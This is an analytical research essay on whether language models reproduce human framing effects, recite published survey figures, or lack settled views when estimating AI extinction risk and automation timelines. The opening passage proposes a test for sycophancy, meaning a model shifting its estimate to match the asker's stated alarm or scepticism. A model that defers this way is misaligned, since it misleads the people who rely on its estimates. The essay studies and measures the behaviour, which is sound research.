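An experimenter could test the effect of the asker's opinion by adding one sentence before the question. In one version the asker would say they are very worried that AI will end humanity, and in another that they find such fears absurd. Because the added sentences are of similar length, the difference between the two answers would measure the effect of the opinion. Attributing the same opinions to a stranger would help to separate deference to the asker from treating the opinion as evidence. If the model's answer shifts more for the asker's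 opinion than for the stranger's, the excess is probably sycophancy. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) uses a similar design for other subjects, measuring how far a single sentence moves a model's stated probability.

A test of whether the asker's alarm changes a model's estimate should also include a misspelled version of the neutral question. If typing errors move the estimate as much as alarm does, the model is unsteady in general rather than sycophantic. Each version also needs a separate conversation, because a model's earlier answers can affect its later ones. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that the mechanisms behind this effect differ between models, between post-training releases of a model, and between system prompts.

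AI Impacts could run a matching test on researchers by adding a sentence about the organizers' views to a random half of its questionnaires. It would have to use true statements, such as quotations from two team members who disagree.

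## Why models and experts might respond alike or differently

When rewording a question shifts models' and people's answers in the same direction, the models may have learned the habits of thought that make people sensitive to wording. They may also be repeating descriptions of people's answers in their training data. Or perhaps neither group has a settled view, and both form an answer from cues in the question. More than one of these explanations could be partly true, but how much weight to give a model's agreement with experts depends on which ones are.

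### Inheriting framing effects from human writing

The inheritance argument has three premises:

1. Language models learn mainly from human writing.
2. Human writing carries the associations that produce framing effects in people.
3. A model that learns these associations will respond to them as people do.

If the premises are true, models should show human framing effects even on questions that nobody has asked before.

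*Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) gives some reason to think that framing effects come partly from associations between words, which a model could learn from text without having any emotions. ChatGPT rated a medicine's efficacy at 5 on a seven-point scale in all 11 trials with positive wording and at 4 in all 11 trials with negative wording. People's ratings averaged 5.2 and 4.6. The paper also cites earlier research in which framing effects seemed to disappear when people read a problem in a foreign language. The usual explanation is that a foreign language creates emotional distance, but the paper suggests that part of the effect may instead come from word associations, which are stronger in a person's native language.

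The inheritance argument is more plausible for some framing effects than for others. The loss-of-control question brings to mind familiar stories, and a model trained on those stories might overrate the danger, as researchers seem to. It is much harder to name an association that would make researchers place HLMI 34 years away when they give probabilities and 17 years away when they give dates. That gap may come from filling in a scale, which leaves little trace in writing. The argument is therefore a reason to expect models to respond as experts do to the loss-of-control wording, but it offers no clear prediction about answer formats.

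A different problem with the third premise is that what people write can differ from what most people think. People tend to overestimate how long pharaohs reigned because they apply modern life expectancy to ancient Egypt. Zhu and Griffiths found GPT-4's predictions of the same quantity more appropriate, presumably because people who write about pharaohs know more about them than the average person does. Similarly, much of the writing on AI timelines comes from people who have thought about the subject far more than the typical survey respondent, so a model might learn their habits rather than the respondents'.

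Models' choices also resemble people's less than the argument would suggest. In Ge and colleagues' experiments with money gambles, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the leading model closest to people, with a correlation of only 0.42. Leading models of the same type (reasoning or conversational) had correlations above 0.8 with one another. The gambles emphasized ways people depart from maximizing the average payoff, so models might match people better on ordinary choices.

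### The effect of post-training

Human writing dominates only the first stage of training, and post-training could remove, add or hide framing effects. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested models from the GPT-3, Mistral and T5 families for three decision and reasoning biases other than framing. The biases were stronger in models that had undergone instruction tuning, a form of post-training on example requests and responses. The study left open whether the tuning created the biases or only made existing ones more apparent.

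In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether models' biases come mainly from pre-training or from instruction data. They tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, repeated each combination with three random seeds, and measured 32 biases, including the framing effect. Models with the same pre-training had more similar biases than models tuned on the same instruction data. On a score where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by pre-training scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned showed the same pattern.

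This is the best evidence for the inheritance argument, but it is limited. A score of 0.104 is still low, and the two original models differ in architecture as well as in training text. The experiment also can't show which features of the text matter, or whether they relate to human associations. The models are small and old by current standards.

Pre-training alone had produced little bias on the measures the team used to choose its models. For example, on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, T5's score rose from −0.03 to 0.50 after tuning on its own data, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32. Most models kept the same direction after the swap. Pre-training thus seems to have set the direction of the bias, but the bias became visible only after post-training.

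Current models go through much more post-training than the models in the swap experiment did. Some models react to gain-loss wording and others don't, and Ge and colleagues traced this difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning, which the swap experiment didn't include. Tjuatja and colleagues found that chat versions of Llama 2 responded less than the original versions to most wording changes that affect people. Inheritance is therefore at most a tendency that later training can weaken, and we can't use it to predict how a particular commercial model will respond.

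### Does the effect survive a new story?

If a model had inherited a general habit, the habit should persist when the story changes. Jev's reaction to gain-loss wording reversed in an edited problem. But Imperatrice and colleagues found that Jev showed the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue a project because of money already spent, in both a famous problem and an edited version. Mentioning past spending raised the probability that Jev gave to further investment from 1% to 6–7% in the famous version and from 0% to about 9% in the edited one. Jev never chose to invest, so a study of its choices alone would have missed the effect. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* looked only at choices and found practically no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120b.

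The same study tested gain-loss wording on gpt-oss-120b with the textbook disease problem and with a similar problem on an invented subject. Some prompts named the psychological experiment, while others presented the problem as a routine task. The table shows how far the share of sure choices fell under loss wording, in percentage points:

| | Textbook problem | Invented problem |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as a routine task | 2 | 2 |
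| Experiment named | 62 | 79 |

If the model had inherited a habit, the effect should have appeared in the routine task too. If it had remembered the published result, the effect should have been larger in the textbook problem than in the invented one. The study suggests that the model may instead have learned that participants in framing experiments gamble more under loss wording, and may follow this pattern when told it is in such an experiment.

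With only one problem of each kind, the difference between 62 and 79 may not mean much. The script also can't explain every model's behavior, because all six of Chandramouli and Gernand's models showed gaps of at least 27 points without being told the experiment's name. Those models answered without reasoning, whereas gpt-oss-120b normally reasons first, which may be why they behaved differently.

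### Repeating published figures

The recitation argument also starts from the training text, but from specific documents in it rather than general associations:

1. The training data contain published survey questions and their results.
2. A survey's wording leads a model to recall the results published with it.
3. The model then gives those results as its own answer.

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. *Machine Psychology* (2023) describes it as a common weakness of studies that give models published psychology tests word for word, since the models may reproduce familiar sequences of tokens. If models are reciting in this way, their answers should be steady for famous wordings and unsteady for new ones.

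The first premise is probably true of the AI Impacts survey, but outsiders can't check it. Kauk says only that the question and published answers to it may have been in the training data. The models' release dates don't help, because although the oldest models in Kauk's study came out before the 2023 survey, the 2022 survey had already reported the same 5% median for the same question. One would therefore expect similar estimates from older and newer models whether or not they were reciting published answers.

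The main evidence for the second premise is that 18% of the explanations in Kauk's study mentioned surveys, polls, experts, researchers, scholars or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers "are not independent judgments" and probably reflect the training data, including expert polls, as well as developers' choices in post-training. But the 18% is hard to interpret, because a model can cite experts in support of a number it produced some other way, and it can repeat a published number without naming the source. Kauk adds that more models may have referred to experts in reasoning that the study didn't analyze.

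*CogGym* (2026) offers some evidence against the premise. Models saw only the materials from a published experiment and had to name the paper it came from. Proprietary models gave the exact title 3.26% of the time and open models 0.11%, and recognizing the paper did not seem to affect how well a model's answers matched human data. But an exact title is harder to recall than AI researchers' median answer of 5%, and writers have probably repeated that figure much more often than the results of a typical psychology experiment.

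A more serious problem for the recitation argument is that the models didn't give the published answer. On the same question, the researchers' median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, while the models' median was 10.0%. The models may have blended several published figures, including the 10% median for loss of control, but if any mixture of published numbers counts as recitation, the argument predicts very little. *Machine Psychology* also notes that models favor tokens that are common in their training data. "10%" is a common way to describe a modest risk, so a model might produce it without recalling any survey.

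The answers weren't very steady, since a single answer differed from the same model's average by roughly 4 percentage points. The question had only one wording, so we can't tell whether another wording would have produced more variation.

Tests on other topics give mixed support to the prediction about famous and new wordings. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) used the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley. As predicted, most models were inconsistent between the classic wording and an equivalent story about an airplane crash. But many were also inconsistent within the trolley story. Some judged diverting the trolley permissible but didn't divert it, and others judged it wrong but diverted it.

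*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* found a clearer sign of recall with the Asch experiment, in which people hear others give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line and often go along with it. When the prompt named the experiment and told the model to be agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B followed the wrong majority in 46% of trials. This fell to 4% when invented symbols replaced the lines. Under the same conditions, gpt-oss-120b fell only from 97% to 86%, so dependence on the famous version seems to vary a lot between models.

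### How recitation could reproduce the gap between tasks and occupations

A model could show the same gap between HLMI and FAOL as the researchers by reciting published forecasts, without any human-like bias. Reports of the 2023 survey place the year 2047 near the phrase "every task" and 2116 near "all occupations". Pre-training on these reports makes a model more likely to produce each year after the matching phrase. If someone then asks about the two milestones in separate conversations, the model answers 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

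The model would show the same 69-year gap as the researchers, but for a different reason. It would not have compared tasks with occupations, taken "task" to mean a small piece of work, or thought about which job would be the last to be automated.

Recitation could also produce no gap. Most works that report the survey's dates give only the date for tasks, so a model's training data may contain 2047 many times and 2116 rarely. The model might then answer 2047 to both questions. The matching answers would look like sound reasoning, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, but they could simply reflect which date writers quote more often.

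Exact years could help to detect recitation. Grace and colleagues calculated the year 2116 from curves fitted to researchers' forecasts. A model that worked out its own forecast would be no more likely to answer 2116 than 2115 or 2120, so a model that repeatedly answers 2116 is almost certainly reciting the published figure.

Recitation should also fail on questions that have no published answer. For example, no survey has a headline figure for the chance that machines can do every job within 13 years, but asking for it would keep the distinction between tasks and occupations. If the gap remained under several such variations, recitation alone would be a poor explanation. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from training and seeing whether a model's stated risk stays the same, a more direct test that only people who train models could run.

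### No settled view to report

The unformed-view argument applies to both experts and models. Its premise is that someone with a settled opinion about an event will give roughly the same answer however the question is worded. But answers change a great deal with the wording, so most respondents must have no settled opinion, and a survey mainly records answers they came up with on the spot.

Most experts in the AI Impacts survey were forecasting something they had not thought about extensively, which supports the argument in their case. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, and 10.3% about its social impacts. Grace and colleagues cite these figures for a different purpose, as evidence that the survey did not mainly attract people with an ideological interest in the future of AI.

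Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many noisy forecasts can still be fairly accurate. Averaging cancels out individual errors that point in different directions, but it doesn't remove an error that wording causes in a whole group, so adding respondents would not close the gap between the forecasts from the two answer formats.

One reply is that respondents may hold settled views about different events. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) describes work on the disease problem in which the framing effect largely disappeared once Mandel accounted for how people interpret the numbers. Someone who reads "200" as at least 200 is comparing different programs than someone who reads it as exactly 200. Similarly, a researcher could firmly expect machines to do all bounded tasks by 2047 and all jobs only by 2116.

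The reply is much weaker for answer formats, because both formats ask about the same milestone. The twofold gap between formats is therefore better evidence of unformed views than the nearly fourfold gap between tasks and occupations.

A view can also be settled but imprecise, which casts doubt on the first premise. Suppose a researcher firmly believes that extinction from AI is unlikely but far from negligible, and would accept any figure from 2% to 15%. The question's wording might then determine which figure the researcher gives. That range spans 2.2 in log-odds, which is larger than the differences between answers to the survey's extinction wordings. It is far too narrow to explain why the public's answers fell by more than 13 in log-odds when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds and gave examples of rare events.

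A large average shift doesn't show that every respondent lacks a view, because the few who had thought extensively about timing might have given the same forecast in either format. AI Impacts' public data could help check this. If 7.6% of the 1,714 people who answered about HLMI had thought extensively about timing, the group would include about 130 people, or 65 per format. If their forecasts differed much less between formats than other respondents' did, that would suggest that thinking about the subject produces steadier views.

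*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 judged 28 pairs of gambles over 25,920 calls. The models often chose the safer gamble, which had a modest payoff, but put a higher price on the riskier one in a separate session. Psychologists found the same type of reversal in people in the 1970s. The models' separate judgments often disagreed even at the highest reasoning settings, which suggests that the models had no fixed value for each gamble.

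That experiment concerns preferences, but a model without fixed preferences could still have a stable estimate of a risk. The consistency checks on forecasts are closer to the question about AI risk. GPT-5.1's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the total was off by roughly 22 percentage points, partly because its answers varied between runs.

Giving the same answer under different wordings is weaker evidence of a settled view in a model than in a person. If a researcher gives the same probability under five unfamiliar wordings, the most natural explanation is that the researcher has a view. A model might do the same by reproducing a published number it associates with the subject. Large framing effects can still count against a settled view in both groups.

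### What agreement under one wording can show

Suppose that a researcher and a model both give a 10% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI. Someone then asks each of them for the chance that it happens through loss of control:

| Question | Researcher | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause involving AI | 10% | 10% |
| Loss of control only | 15% | 6% |

The researcher's answer rises because the new wording brings a vivid story to mind. The model's answer falls because it assigns 60% of its original risk to loss of control and the rest to other causes. In log-odds, the researcher moves by +0.46 and the model by −0.55. Someone who saw only the first row might use the model as a stand-in for the researcher, and would then get the size and direction of the researcher's shift wrong.

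In this example the model's answers are more coherent, since a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that contains it. A model can thus fail as a substitute for an expert because it reasons better than the expert does. Their agreement on the first question also didn't mean that they produced the number in similar ways.

Agreement is worth more if the model didn't have access to the expert results. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which compares models with participants in published studies, states this condition formally. If π<sub>h</sub> is the probability that an effect exists in people, given their data, and π<sub>a</sub> is the same for the model, its basic agreement score is

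π<sub>h</sub>π<sub>a</sub> + (1 − π<sub>h</sub>)(1 − π<sub>a</sub>).

If both probabilities are 90%, the score is 0.82. The formula assumes that chance errors in the human data are independent of chance errors in the model's answers. *HumanStudy-Bench* justifies this assumption by arguing that the model wasn't trained on the participants' specific responses. Kauk's warning about training data casts doubt on that assumption for the AI Impacts survey.

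If a model's answers are not independent of the researchers' answers, agreement between them can make a chance result look confirmed. The researchers' median doubled when the question named loss of control, but that jump depended on a small difference that chance could have changed. A model that had memorized the two medians would also double its answer, which would seem to confirm that the wording has a large effect.

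Several matches on new wordings would be much better evidence than one. Suppose a model with human-like reactions shifts in the same direction as experts 80% of the time, and a model with unrelated reactions does so 50% of the time. One match multiplies the odds in favor of human-like reactions by only 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, while ten independent matches multiply them by 1.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 110. But if the experts' results were already public, a model that copied them would also match nearly every time, and we could not tell copying from a human-like reaction even after ten matches.

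AI Impacts could avoid this problem by testing models on any new wording before it publishes the researchers' answers. The models could not then have memorized how the new wording changed those answers, though they could still have read about earlier surveys.
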